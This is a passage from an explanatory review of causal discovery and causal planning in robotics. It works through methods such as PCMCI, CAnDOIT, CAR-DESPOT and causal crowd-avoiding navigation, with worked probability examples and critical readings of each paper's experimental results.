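An extension called PCMCI+ also looks for effects within a single time step, where timing does not show which variable causes which. A third variable sometimes reveals the direction. Suppose that a leaking roof and mopping both wet the floor. The leak and the mopping are unrelated overall, but if the floor is wet and the roof is not leaking, mopping becomes more likely. This pattern shows that both arrows point towards the floor. The directions of other arrows within a time step may remain undecided.

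PCMCI assumes that the recorded variables include every common cause. If an unrecorded crowd slows both the robot and a person, the method may draw an arrow between them. A version called LPCMCI allows for hidden common causes, but it leaves more arrows undecided. The mechanisms must also stay the same throughout the recording, and the readings must be frequent enough to separate a cause from its effect.

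A further assumption, called faithfulness, is that effects do not cancel out. Howard (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, gives an example in which one variable affects another by two routes, with strengths a and c along one and b and d along the other. The total effect is ac + bd, and when this is zero, the two variables look unrelated. Howard considers such cases rare because the strengths must have exactly the right values. They may be less rare in robots, whose controllers are designed to cancel disturbances. If a drone leans into the wind just enough to stay in place, wind and position will look unrelated in its log. *TCD-Arena* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how well causal discovery methods perform when their assumptions fail.

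### In the laboratory and on the road

The walking experiment tested ROS-Causal, software that lets a robot run PCMCI on board while it collects data. Fifteen people took part, seven of them researchers who regularly work with robots. Each walked for about five minutes in a 5 by 8.2 metre room while the robot followed a fixed rectangular route and tracked them with a laser scanner. Castri and colleagues compared the resulting graphs with a graph from a simulation that had matched their expectations.

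The robot recovered that graph from 90 to 210 seconds of data, sampled ten times a second. Less data was not enough, and slower sampling made the graph worse. More data also made it worse, which the paper attributes to overfitting in the independence test. Analysing two minutes of data took about 100 seconds. The trial shows that a robot can learn a causal graph on board, but it is a limited test of whether the graph is true. One of the expected arrows, from speed to distance, follows from simple geometry, and the trial did not measure how strong the arrows were or whether they helped the robot predict anything.

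Traffic proved much harder. In *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) tested ten causal discovery methods on scenes in which one car follows another and a third drives independently. The follower responds when the leader brakes or speeds up, so the correct graph has one arrow, from leader to follower. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The best methods scored close to 1 on computer-generated scenes, but none scored above about 0.565 on real ones.

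Howard repeated the benchmark in his thesis with 115 motorway scenes instead of the original 3,395, and allowed more than one unrelated vehicle per scene. The two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable.

| Scenes | Number | Best method | PCMCI | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German motorways | 115 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Streets in Palo Alto | 50 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Computer-generated | 100 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.44 |

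These figures overstate how well the methods work, since each is the method's best score over several settings. On the motorways, the best-scoring method, DYNOTEARS, found the true link in 80% of scenes, but on average only 12% of the links it drew were real. The motorway scoring also accepted links drawn in the wrong direction. The score on streets may be higher because Howard hand-picked scenes with obvious reactions.

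He gives two main reasons for the gap between real and generated scenes. Real drivers' reaction times vary, whereas the generated follower always reacts after half a second. Real cars in a convoy also interact only a few times in a scene of 30 seconds or less, compared with twelve times in about a minute in the generated scenes. Frequent interaction may also explain why PCMCI did well in the laboratory, where the robot's route repeatedly put it in the person's way.

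A later approach looks for the causes of single actions rather than a pattern that holds throughout the recording. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023) uses simulated alternatives to what happened to test, for example, whether the follower would still have had a reason to brake if the leader had not. Howard reports that this method did better than the ones in his benchmark. But it depends on a good enough model of what drivers want.

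### Settling an arrow by experiment

Suppose that in the hospital robot's log, the robot and the people near it tend to slow down within the same time step. People may be reacting to the robot, the robot may be reacting to people, or both may be reacting to something not recorded in the log. The robot can test the first explanation by choosing its own speed at random for a while. If people still slow down when it does, its speed affects theirs. If they don't, the first explanation is wrong, but the other two remain. To tell those apart, somebody would have to ask people to change their pace.

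CAnDOIT, an algorithm that Castri's group published in 2024, extends LPCMCI to use data from such experiments. It tests the experimental and ordinary data together. Analysing the experimental data separately would give a different graph, because an intervention removes the arrows into the variable that the robot sets. For each intervention, CAnDOIT adds an artificial variable with a single arrow into the variable that the robot controls. The artificial variable is zero in ordinary data and holds the chosen value during an experiment. Nothing in the system can affect it, so if people's speed depends on it, the influence must have passed through the robot's speed. The algorithm removes the artificial variables at the end.

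The tests compared CAnDOIT with LPCMCI on randomly generated systems with 5 to 12 recorded variables, and many of these systems also had hidden common causes. Each method received 1,300 readings. LPCMCI's were all ordinary readings, while 300 of CAnDOIT's came from experiments on variables whose arrows LPCMCI had left undecided. CAnDOIT recovered the graphs more accurately. Each undecided arrow doubles the number of possible graphs, so five leave 32. The tests also included a simulated robot arm, but no physical robot.

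Experiments are better at confirming some links than at excluding others. *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) used the same principle, that a variable which still depends on another after an intervention must lie downstream of it. When its method concluded from experimental data that two variables were independent, it was right 97.22% of the time. But it found only 6.18% of the independent pairs, so most of the arrows it could have ruled out remained possible. Experiments can also be dangerous. Howard and Kunze consider them unsuitable for traffic, where testing whether a driver reacts to sudden braking could cause a crash.

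### Learning in a simulator

A robot's control system can be tested in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) describes a program that gives the control system sequences of instructions and records the simulated results. If a delivery robot has only ever carried blue crates, for example, its records might suggest that it can carry only blue ones. Having it try a red crate would show whether that is true. The program varies the starting conditions to find out when an action is possible, and varies the actions to find out what they change. The resulting model describes the robot to its users, and the robot does not act on it. The method works in settings that do not change, involve no chance, and are fully observable by the program.

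A simulator contains only the causes that its programmers put in it. A robot that learned from the simulated corridor would conclude that its light always works. For this reason, Castri and colleagues followed their simulation with real people. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) also moves from simulation to real human environments.

### Keeping several graphs

If the data fit more than one causal graph, a robot can plan with many. Murillo-González and colleagues assign a probability to every possible arrow. They first train a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from all of its inputs, and measure how much each input contributes to each prediction. A larger contribution gives the arrow a higher probability, between 2% and 98%. They then train a second network that draws a random graph from these probabilities each time it makes a prediction,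 and uses only the inputs that the graph allows. The planner therefore considers an action's effects under many graphs.

They compared this with using a single fixed graph on two simulated tasks, each repeated ten times. Performance with the fixed graph was 3.2% lower at balancing a pole on a cart and 5.8% lower at pushing an object with an arm. The larger gains came from a comparison with a standard model that had no graph. With noisy position estimates, a simulated wheeled robot completed one mission in 85.7% of runs, compared with 55.7% for the standard model. On a steeper route, it succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 2.8%. This second comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having a graph from the benefit of keeping several. A physical robot also drove outdoors, as a demonstration without measured results.

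The probabilities reflect how much the network relies on each input to make predictions, but they do not come from a causal test. The network may rely on a yellow sign as readily as on a wet floor. In the pole-balancing task, where the true graph is known, the probabilities mostly matched it, but the probability for one real arrow, from the pole's rotation to the cart's speed, was too low. Murillo-González and colleagues acknowledge this, and call their model causally informed because it borrows ideas from causal theory without strictly following it.

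### From camera images to variables

All of these methods start with variables that somebody has already named and measured. A camera records millions of pixels, and no single pixel shows whether the floor is wet. Causal representation learning aims to find the right variables in such data automatically. This is impossible in general without further assumptions or interventions, however many images the robot collects.

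A small example shows why. Suppose that only two things vary in a corridor: how wet the floor is, w, and how bright the light is, l. Suppose also that they are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other quantities:

a = (w + l) / √2

b = (w − l) / √2

These are also independent and follow the same normal distribution. Anyone who knows a and b can work out w and l, and so the whole image. A network that describes each image by a and b will therefore reproduce the images exactly as well as one that uses w and l, and nobody can tell from more images which description is right. The difference matters when somebody acts, because mopping the floor changes w without changing l, but it changes both a and b. A robot that treated a as a cause it could set separately would be planning to wet the floor and turn up the lights together.

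In this example, one remedy is for the robot to compare images from before and after mopping, with the light unchanged, and look for a description in which only one variable changes. Another is to make extra assumptions. If an image were a simple weighted sum of its factors, and at most one factor followed a normal distribution, statistics alone could separate the factors, but real cameras form images in more complicated ways.

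Some systems find causal relations directly in video. Howard and Kunze mention one that picks out key points on clothing and works out how they are physically connected. They warn that such systems rely on neural networks, which are hard to verify and may perform worse in new surroundings. Engineers can also choose a variable themselves, such as whether a floor is wet, and train a detector on photographs that people have labelled wet or dry. The robot's causal model then depends on the detector, which may mistake a polished dry floor for a wet one.

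## How does a robot plan with a causal model, and does it do better?

A robot with a causal model still has to use it to plan a sequence of actions. The drone that estimated the wind and then chose a speed made a single decision, but most jobs take many, and an early choice can limit later ones. Researchers have built causal planners for crossing a grid, stacking blocks and finding a way through a crowd. They have also used a causal model to correct a robot that already had an ordinary planner. In most of these experiments, the robot with the causal model did better than the one it was compared with. Only the grid experiment compared two planners that were otherwise identical, so it is hard to tell whether causal reasoning explains the better results in the others.

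### Searching a tree of possible futures

The grid planner is CAR-DESPOT, which Cannizzaro and Kunze published in 2023. It modifies an existing planner, AR-DESPOT, for problems in which the robot cannot see everything that matters. Both planners build a tree of possible futures:

1. The root of the tree is the robot's current belief.
2. One branch leaves the root for each action, and each of these splits again for each observation that might follow. The pattern repeats, in the experiments to a depth of 15 steps.
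3. The full tree would be too large to search, so the planner draws a limited number of random scenarios (500 in the experiments) and explores only branches that these scenarios reach, starting with the most promising.
4. The planner works back from the ends of the branches to the root. It averages over the observations, which the robot cannot control, and takes the best of the actions, which it can.
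5. The robot carries out only the first action of the best plan. It then takes a new reading, updates its belief and builds a new tree.

To follow a scenario, the planner draws a next state at random from a transition function after each action. AR-DESPOT draws it from P(s′ | s, a) and CAR-DESPOT from P(s′ | s, do(a)). The rest of the search is the same. The difference matters when the transition function comes from logs with a hidden confounder, because P(s′ | s, a) can then give the wrong probabilities for an action's effects. That error enters every simulated future that passes through the affected state, and a longer search does not remove it.

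### A magnet beside the short route

Cannizzaro and Kunze tested the planner on a simplified inspection job in simulation. The robot has to travel from the bottom left corner to the top left corner of a grid three cells wide and four long. Two cells in the middle column are blocked, so it can take a short route of three moves up the left side or a long route of seven moves round the right. Each move has a 10% chance of drifting diagonally, and a run ends if the robot hits a blocked cell or the edge of the grid.

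An electromagnet in the upper blocked cell disturbs the robot's sense of direction in the neighbouring cell, the last one before the goal on the short route. In that cell the robot's heading is correct 80% of the time, 90° too far left 10% of the time, and 90° too far right 10% of the time. The robot has no sensor that could detect the error. If it tries to move up with a wrong heading, it goes sideways and almost always crashes.

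The magnet is a confounder because it also affects which way the robot moves by reflex, and the logs record a robot that was acting by reflex:

| Heading | How often | Chance that the reflex is to move up | Result of trying to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 5% | Usually reaches the goal |
| Wrong by 90° | 20% | 85% | Usually crashes |

If the robot chooses to move up deliberately, its choice carries no information about the heading, which is still correct 80% of the time. The robot then has a 90% chance of not drifting:

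P(goal | s, do(up)) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

The logs give a different picture. The reflex was to move up with a correct heading in 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of all cases, and with a wrong heading in 0.2 × 0.85 = 17%. Moving up therefore makes up 21% of the log, and the heading was correct in only 4 of every 21 of those moves:

P(goal | s, up) = (0.04 / 0.21) × 0.9 = 17%

The planners used estimates rather than these exact values. Cannizzaro and Kunze obtained 72% and 19% from simulated data and random sampling. The drone's pilots had flown fast in calm air, which made a dangerous speed look safe. This reflex has the opposite effect and makes a good move look bad, so a planner that relies on the log will avoid the short route.

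CAR-DESPOT gets the right figure because its data included the heading error, which a survey team is assumed to have measured in advance. From 800,000 simulated records, it learned the probability of moving in each direction to within 0.01. It makes the same adjustment that worked for the drone. On a real site, somebody would have to suspect the magnet before bringing an instrument to measure it. Cannizzaro expects engineers to discover such influences when robots behave unexpectedly in early deployments, then add sensors and survey the site again.

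The robot could do better still by treating its reflex as evidence about its heading. If its reflex is to move up, the heading is wrong in 17 of 21 cases, and following the reflex leads to a crash about 80% of the time. By the rules of the grid, choosing "right" instead would lead to a crash 24% of the time and reach the goal at once 36% of the time. This is much safer because a heading off by 90° one way would send the robot up to the goal, and a heading off by 90° the other way would send it back down the corridor unharmed. If its reflex is to go left or right, the heading is almost certainly correct, and moving up succeeds 88% of the time. This calculation is counterfactual because it is based on what would happen if the robot did something other than what it was about to do. Cannizzaro and Kunze cite a theoretical result that counterfactual plans can beat plans based on do(a), but CAR-DESPOT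 does not use them.

### A small gain in 100 runs

Each planner made 100 runs with the learned probabilities. The robot reached the goal 53 times with CAR-DESPOT and 42 times with the standard planner. If the two planners were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

The scores are also inconclusive. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, a crash costs 50 and each move costs 1, with later points counting for slightly less. A run straight to the goal is worth about 87 points. The average scores, with their standard errors, were:

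| Transition probabilities | Standard planner | CAR-DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from data | 0.74 ± 7.73 | 21.93 ± 9.21 |
| True values | 10.81 ± 8.53 | 15.54 ± 9.34 |

With the true values, the difference of about 5 points is less than half its standard error. The choice of route is better evidence that the correction works as intended. With the learned model, CAR-DESPOT took the short route in all 100 runs, while the standard planner took the long one far more often. The gain from the correction depends on how much worse the wrong route is, and here both routes often ended in a crash.

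Cannizzaro and Kunze chose the reflex probabilities to make the confounding visible, so their experiment does not show how often robots face this problem. The experiment had only 12 states, yet the planner took 150 seconds on a desktop computer to choose each move. That is far too slow for a moving robot, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead.

### Stacking blocks with a probabilistic program

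There are too many possible piles of blocks to write out a table of transition probabilities for them all, so *COBRA-PPM* (Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues, 2024) uses a probabilistic program. This is ordinary computer code in which some steps draw random values. Running it forwards simulates what might happen, and fixing some of its values to match the robot's observations shows which hidden values are likely.

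The robot looks at a tower of 7.5 cm cubes through its camera and has to add another cube without knocking the tower over. It considers 25 positions on the top face, arranged in a 5 by 5 grid. For each one, the program draws 50 versions of events. In each version it picks plausible true positions for the blocks, given the camera's error, and adds a random error to the placement. A physics simulator then works out whether the tower stands. The share of versions in which it does estimates

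P(stable | z, do(place at x, y))

where z is what the camera saw. The robot keeps positions with a probability above 80% that are also within 20 percentage points of the best one, and aims for the middle of the group. Aiming for the middle leaves room for the arm to miss on any side.

In simulation, the robot attempted ten placements on each of 50 towers and succeeded in 471 of 500 attempts, or 94.2%. A simple rule, which always puts the new block in the centre of the top one, succeeded in 372, or 74.4%. Without placement errors, the robot succeeded 50 times out of 50 and the rule 35 times out of 50. The rule fails when the top block is already off centre, because centring another block on it can tip the whole tower. Ten attempts on the same tower are not ten independent tests, but a gap of almost 20 percentage points across 50 towers is unlikely to be luck.

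The rule is a weak baseline, however, because it ignores everything below the top block. A robot that calculated the tower's centre of gravity would have been a stronger one. Treating the action as an intervention also does not change the predicted probabilities. In this model, the robot's choice depends only on what its camera sees, and the prediction already takes that into account, so no confounder remains and P(stable | z, do(a)) equals P(stable | z, a). The gain comes from simulating the physics and allowing for errors. A physics simulator is a causal model in the broad sense that it computes what follows from an action, so the trial supports predicting consequences before acting, but it provides no evidence about correcting for confounding.

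The program correctly predicted whether a tower would stand in 88.6% of 1,000 randomly generated cases. Its precision and recall imply that about two thirds of the towers were stable, so always guessing "stable" would have scored about 66%. Of the towers that the program predicted would stand, 4.5% fell. These figures slightly overstate the program's accuracy because Cannizzaro and colleagues chose the cut-off between "stable" and "unstable" on the same 1,000 towers.

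One simplification probably made the robot overestimate how stable its towers would be. The simulated arm's placement errors had standard deviations of 1.79 and 2.77 cm in the two horizontal directions, but only 0.15 cm vertically. The program uses the average of the three, 1.57 cm, in every direction, so it underestimates the horizontal errors, which are the ones that topple towers. Cannizzaro lists mistakes in this error model among the likely reasons for the 29 failures.

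The same system also ran on a physical Toyota service robot without retuning. Starting from one block, the robot had to place two more, and it succeeded in four of five trials. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so Cannizzaro presents the trials as a demonstration that the system can run on real hardware, not as a measurement of how well it works.

### Routes that avoid an expected crowd

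Luca Castri, Gloria Beraldo and Nicola Bellotto took a causal planner further into the physical world. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes a wheeled robot that predicts where people will gather and plans a route around them. Its map consists of waypoints joined by straight stretches. The cost of going from waypoint u to the next waypoint v is

c(u, v) = λ_δ δ(u, v) + λ_D D̂(v) + λ_L L̂(u, v)

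where δ is the distance, D̂ is the expected density of people at v, and L̂ is the expected use of battery. The weights λ_δ, λ_D and λ_L are 1, 10 and 5. Two queries to the causal model supply the forecasts:

D̂(v) = E[D | do(T = t), W = v]

L̂(u, v) = E[L | do(S = 0.5 m/s)]

Here E is an expected value, T the time, W the waypoint and S the robot's speed. With these weights, an expected density of one person per square metre at a waypoint counts against a route as much as ten extra metres of driving.

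A standard search method called A* then finds the lowest-cost route. It extends the most promising partial routes first, ranking each by its cost so far plus the straight-line distance to the goal. The remaining cost can never be less than that distance, so A* always finds the lowest-cost route if there is one. However, the costs depend on forecasts, which may be wrong, and the robot plans only once, at the start of each run.

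The causal graph came from two simulated hours of driving at a conference, one at a poster session and one at a buffet. In the graph, time and place affect how many people are present, people and obstacles slow the robot down, and its speed affects the battery. The team assumed that these relations also hold in a real building and that only the probabilities differ. The physical robot used a laser scanner to track 20 volunteers for two minutes in each setting, then replaced the simulated probabilities with the frequencies it had observed. Learning a new graph would have taken about two hours of recording. The robot would need a new graph if people deliberately blocked it, because that would change the relations. Each update also changes the model that a safety case may rely on.

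The team ran 200 simulated trials of each method in each of four settings. In all four, the causal planner completed more tasks than either a planner that takes the shortest path or one that also keeps its distance from people it can see. Two of the settings were in an airport that was not used to learn the graph. There the robot reused the conference graph, with probabilities updated from two minutes of simulated observation.

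For the physical test, volunteers formed queues along a corridor as if at a poster session, and moved between mock food stations in an open area. The only rival was the shortest-path planner:

| Setting | Planner | Planned route | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster session | Shortest path | 21.47 m | 3 of 9 |
| Poster session | Causal | 36.79 m | 10 of 10 |
| Buffet | Shortest path | 19.18 m | 2 of 6 |
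| Buffet | Causal | 30.58 m | 9 of 9 |

The shortest-path robot drove into the crowd, stopped near people and gave up after 15.26 m at the poster session and 6.29 m at the buffet. The causal planner's routes were 71% and 59% longer, but the robot finished both and stayed more than 3.6 m from the centres of the groups. Each query to the causal model took about 0.12 seconds on a map of 29 waypoints, so computing time was not the obstacle it was for CAR-DESPOT.

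The waypoint counts make the test look larger than it was. A robot that gets stuck misses every later waypoint on its route, so the six missed waypoints in the 3 of 9 result come from one failed journey. The table compares two successful journeys with two unsuccessful ones, and the team leaves a larger trial to future work.

### Would an ordinary forecast have done as well?

The crowd forecast contains a do(), but it does no work there. In this graph no arrows point into time, so an intervention has none to remove. Setting the time to three o'clock is therefore the same as looking at the records from three o'clock:

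E[D | do(T = t), W = v] = E[D | T = t, W = v]

The right-hand side is the average number of people per square metre at one place and time, which anyone can compute from a log without a causal graph. A table of past averages would give the planner the same crowd costs. In the physical trials, an even simpler forecast that the volunteers would stay where they were might have been enough, because they stood in arranged places and the robot had observed them there for two minutes.

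The forecast is still useful, because a robot that knows where crowds form can go round them before it gets stuck, and neither rival planner had this information. But the trials do not show whether the graph was a better way to get it than other methods. The graph shows which variables the crowd depends on, which keeps the table small enough to fill in from two minutes of data. An engineer could choose the same variables, place and hour, without any causal theory. A causal model would be more useful if the robot's own movements changed where people stood, but this graph has no arrow from the robot's speed to the crowd.

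Battery use is different because obstacles confound its relationship with speed. An unexpected obstacle, such as a backpack on the floor, slows the robot and makes it use more power to get round. Records of the robot at full speed therefore come mostly from clear corridors and understate how much battery a typical trip needs. The model corrects this by adjusting for obstacles.

The team tested the correction on 50 simulated journeys at each of five obstacle rates, from 10% to 50%. At every rate, the corrected forecast was closer to the measured battery use than the forecast from ordinary conditioning. The corrected forecast is still an approximation, because do(S = 0.5 m/s) describes a robot that holds its speed whatever is in front of it, whereas a real robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s brakes for the backpack.

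In the physical trials, the journeys were so short that battery use was negligible. The trials therefore could not show whether the battery forecast, the only one that needed causal reasoning, was useful. The robot kept out of the crowd by using a forecast that did not need a causal model. A fairer test would add a planner with the same map, weights and two minutes of data, but with a table of average crowds in place of the causal model. On journeys this short, it should choose much the same routes as the causal planner.

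### Correcting a robot as it drives

A causal model can also monitor an ordinary planner and take control only when the robot seems to be moving badly. Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, tried this on a physical robot in the corridors around their laboratory. Their model, which came from research on how people judge robots, predicts whether an observer would call the robot's movement competent. Researchers drew its graph by hand and trained it on people's ratings of a simulated robot. In this version, the rating depends on the robot's starting direction, how much it turns, and whether it gets closer to the goal and turns towards it.

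While the standard software drives, the model predicts eight seconds ahead, assuming that the robot keeps its current speed and rate of turn. If the probability of a "competent" rating is below 50%, the system searches for the smallest change in the movement that would raise it above 50%. The robot follows the new command for one second at no more than 0.1 m/s, and then the system repeats the check. Liang and colleagues ignored predictions of exactly zero, which arose when a movement was unlike anything in the training data.

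They compared 30 corrected runs with 30 runs of the standard software from the same starting points to the same goals, ten in each of three situations. The averages were:

| Measure | Straight: standard | Straight: corrected | Corner: standard | Corner: corrected | Obstacle: standard | Obstacle: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time getting closer to the goal | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.724 | 0.940 | 0.870 | 0.976 |
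| Share of time standing still | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.474 | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| Directness of the path (1 is a straight line) | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.876 | 0.869 | 0.966 |
| Unnecessary turning per metre | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.0 | 0.142 | 1.414 | 0.054 |

When obstacles, including people, were in the way, the corrected robot did better on every measure. On straight runs it did slightly worse, since the standard software had little room for improvement and the corrections mainly slowed the robot down. At corners, it stood still much less but took a less direct path. Liang and colleagues write that the correction reduced unnecessary turning at corners, but their own figures show an increase.

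The predicted rating also rose at corners and near obstacles. This is weak evidence of better driving, because the same model steered and scored the runs. The other measures do not depend on the model, and in a separate check the model's ratings agreed closely with the researchers' own labels on 57 short stretches of driving. But each average comes from only ten runs, with no measure of how much the runs varied. Liang and colleagues also included only runs that reached the goal, apart from one that nearly did, so the comparison cannot show whether the correction made the robot more or less likely to arrive.

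As with the blocks, using do() gives the same prediction as ordinary conditioning, because the planned movement determines every direct cause of the rating in the graph and the graph has no hidden confounder. The trial shows that a model of good movement can help standard navigation software, even when the model comes from a different setting. It does not compare a causal model with a non-causal one trained on the same ratings.

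The graph also has no variable for walls or other obstacles, and in some runs the correction sent the robot close to a wall or straight towards one. Without such a variable the model cannot predict collisions, so collision prediction cannot explain the improvement near obstacles. Liang and colleagues propose a safety filter that would allow corrections only when the robot has enough free space around it. The filter would block many corrections near obstacles, where they helped most.

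## How can a robot work out why something failed, and what would have happened otherwise?

The system that corrected the robot in the corridor searched for the smallest change in movement that would raise a predicted rating. A similar search can explain a failure afterwards by finding the smallest change that would probably have led to success. For example, the explanation "too high" means that a lower drop would probably have worked. This kind of diagnosis relies on what usually follows an action. Accident investigators often need to know what would have happened in the one case that failed, which is harder to establish.

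### Explaining a fallen cube

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, built such a search for a robot that stacks one 5 cm cube on another. They simulated 20,000 drops with random horizontal offsets, drop heights and cube colours, which rules out confounders. A causal discovery method identified the offsets and drop height, but not the colours, as causes of the outcome. The resulting model is a causal Bayesian network with a table that gives the probability of success for each combination of offset and height ranges.

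After a failure, the program looks up the range that each setting fell in. It changes one setting at a time and looks up the new chance of success, then tries combinations of changes. It stops at the first result above 80% and reports the settings that differ. In one example, the robot released a cube 1.5 cm off centre from a height of 5 cm, which gave it a 58% chance of staying on. The next lower range of heights raised this to 91%, so the explanation was that the robot had let go too high. Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have raised the chance above 80%. The program reports whichever of these changes it tries first, so its explanation gives one change that would probably have been enough, but not necessarily the only one.

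Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro compared the model with 180 real drops by each of two robots. They scored the match between predicted and measured success rates at 71% for one robot and 69% for the other. The largest errors were at greater heights, where real cubes fell more often than simulated ones. The researchers gave examples of the explanations but did not measure how often the explanations were right or whether they helped anybody.

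A follow-up paper, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022), runs the search before the drop. If the model predicts a failure, the program moves the cube to the middle of the nearest range that should work. In 40,000 simulated drops, this cut failures from 74% to 1.9%. The simulation had no robot in it and placed the cubes at random, up to 3 cm off centre in each direction, so the 74% is not a robot's failure rate. Simply centring every cube might have done as well, but the paper does not test this. The model also wrongly predicted failure for 42% of the cubes that would have stayed on.

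When the task was to stack three cubes on a fourth, the larger model reduced failures from 81% to 20%. A simpler model, trained only on the first cube and with a twentieth of the data, reduced them to 18%. The larger model predicted failure for 97.9% of the towers, including nine in ten of those that would have stood. Its advantage is that it can trace the fall of the third cube back to a poor placement of the first. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro checked each of their examples of this with six physical trials, three before the correction and three after. The model's graph also has an arrow from the second cube's success to the third's, but only because the simulation stopped as soon as a cube fell, so the arrow reflects the design of the experiment as much as the physics.

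### Correcting a rejected plan

In July 2026, a group in Bremen applied diagnosis to plans that a robot has not yet carried out (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery*). They simulated a robot that takes a milk carton from a kitchen counter to a dining table. Each plan has five parameters: two coordinates for where the robot stands at the counter, two for where it stands at the table, and which arm it uses. The robot draws a plan at random from a model of past successes, and a tester, here the simulator, accepts or rejects it.

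After a rejection, the Bremen system identifies one parameter as the primary cause and restricts it to a recommended range, whereas the usual response is just to draw again. It then draws the other parameters to match and tries once more. If that attempt also fails, the system drops the restriction and draws freely again.

The model of past successes is a probability tree, fitted to 1,742 successful runs, which divides the possible plans into boxes and gives each box a probability. The causal circuit is the same tree with extra structure that makes certain calculations exact and fast. Vasantakumaar and colleagues tried the system with a good version of the tree and with a degraded one that had coarser boxes and added noise. Each method attempted 5,000 tasks with each tree. The total numbers of failed attempts, split into first rejections and later ones, were:

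| Tree | Response to a rejection | Tasks whose first plan failed | Further failures | All failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Draw again | 95 | 2 | 97 |
| Good | Causal circuit | 84 | 3 | 87 |
| Degraded | Draw again | 2,286 | 1,994 | 4,280 |
| Degraded | Causal circuit | 2,367 | 307 | 2,674 |

The fall from 97 to 87 was due entirely to luck in how many first plans failed, though the paper presents it as a 10.3% gain in efficiency. A correction can only affect what happens after the first rejection, and the good tree left almost nothing to improve at that stage.

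With the degraded tree, further failures fell by 85%, from 1,994 to 307, which is a larger benefit than the 37% the paper reports. But the paper's averages of 2.86 and 1.13 attempts per recovery overstate the gain, because the first appears to include the final successful attempt and the second does not. The averages for failures alone are 1.86 and 1.13. These results all come from one simulated task.

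### Does the circuit find causes?

Vasantakumaar and colleagues state the adjustment formula that gave the right answer for the drone, in which the other variables keep their overall distribution P(z). The circuit they go on to construct does not apply it. For each range R of a parameter x, it combines two quantities:

P(x in R) and P(y | x in R)

The second is an ordinary conditional probability. It averages over the other parameters, weighting their values by how likely they are to occur with that range, P(z | x). The circuit therefore conditions on the parameter and does not adjust for confounders.

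The diagnosis does not use the outcome y either. The paper's overview describes a score based on the chance of success, but the detailed construction scores each parameter by how common its value was in the training data. The method names the parameter with the least common value as the primary cause and recommends that parameter's most common range. A separate histogram for each parameter should give much the same answers.

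Since the training data contain only successes, they cannot show which values lead to failure. By Bayes' rule,

P(x | success) = P(success | x) P(x) / P(success)

so a value can be rare among successes because it seldom works or because the robot seldom tried it. Suppose that the robot used its left arm in 5% of the recorded runs, and that the left arm works as well as the right. If the tester rejects a left-arm plan because the robot would stand too close to the counter, the system may still pick out the arm as the cause.

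The corrections can still help, because a plan that uses values common among past successes is likely to succeed. A wrong diagnosis does little harm within this loop, since the tester also checks the corrected plan. It could do more harm if an engineer redesigned the arm based on it.

Before the robot starts, a program checks that the branches of the tree cover separate ranges of each parameter. If they do, the calculation counts every value once and gives an exact answer quickly. Vasantakumaar and colleagues call the result a pre-deployment certificate. It covers only the arithmetic, so a circuit with a missing confounder or a wrong list of causes could still pass. A separate safeguard withholds the correction when every parameter of a plan lies outside the range of the training data.

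### Replaying a failed flight

The model of the falling cube predicts that 91% of drops from the lower height succeed. This is a statement about drops in general, and the cube that fell may have been unusual in some way. To ask about that particular drop is to ask a counterfactual question. With a structural causal model, the calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the noise: use what happened to update the probabilities of the unmodelled influences.
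2. Change the action, as in any other intervention.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred noise.

Suppose a drone lost its position on one of the pilots' fast flights, and nobody remembers the wind that day. Would the drone also have lost its position if the pilot had flown slowly? Of the 292 fast flights in the log on which the drone lost its position, 180 were in strong wind and 112 in calm air. There is therefore a 62% probability that the wind was strong, and flying slowly would not have changed the wind. The rest of the answer depends on u₃, the noise term for influences such as glare and featureless ground.

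One possible model has a single noise value for both speeds, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. In strong wind, fast flight fails when the value is below 0.30 and slow flight when it is below 0.10. These thresholds reproduce the loss rates in the log. A fast flight that failed in strong wind must have had a value below 0.30, and a third of such values are also below 0.10. In calm air the thresholds are 0.02 and 0.01, so half of the failed flights would have failed at low speed too:

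0.62 × 1/3 + 0.38 × 1/2 = 40%

A second model draws a separate noise value for each speed. The failure of the fast flight is then evidence about the wind but about nothing else, and slow flight has its usual loss rates:

0.62 × 0.10 + 0.38 × 0.01 = 7%

Both models predict losses on 10.4% of flights if every flight is fast and 3.7% if every flight is slow. Randomised trials cannot show which model is right, however many flights they include, because no flight can be both fast and slow in the same circumstances. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that two models can predict the same effects for every action and still give different answers about an individual case.

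Knowing how the failure happened can help to choose between the two models when trials can't settle the question. If the camera images show that the drone was over a wide stretch of blank concrete, slow flight would have faced the same difficulty, so the first model is closer to the truth. If a brief flash of sunlight blinded the camera, a slower drone would have passed that spot at another moment, so the second model is closer.

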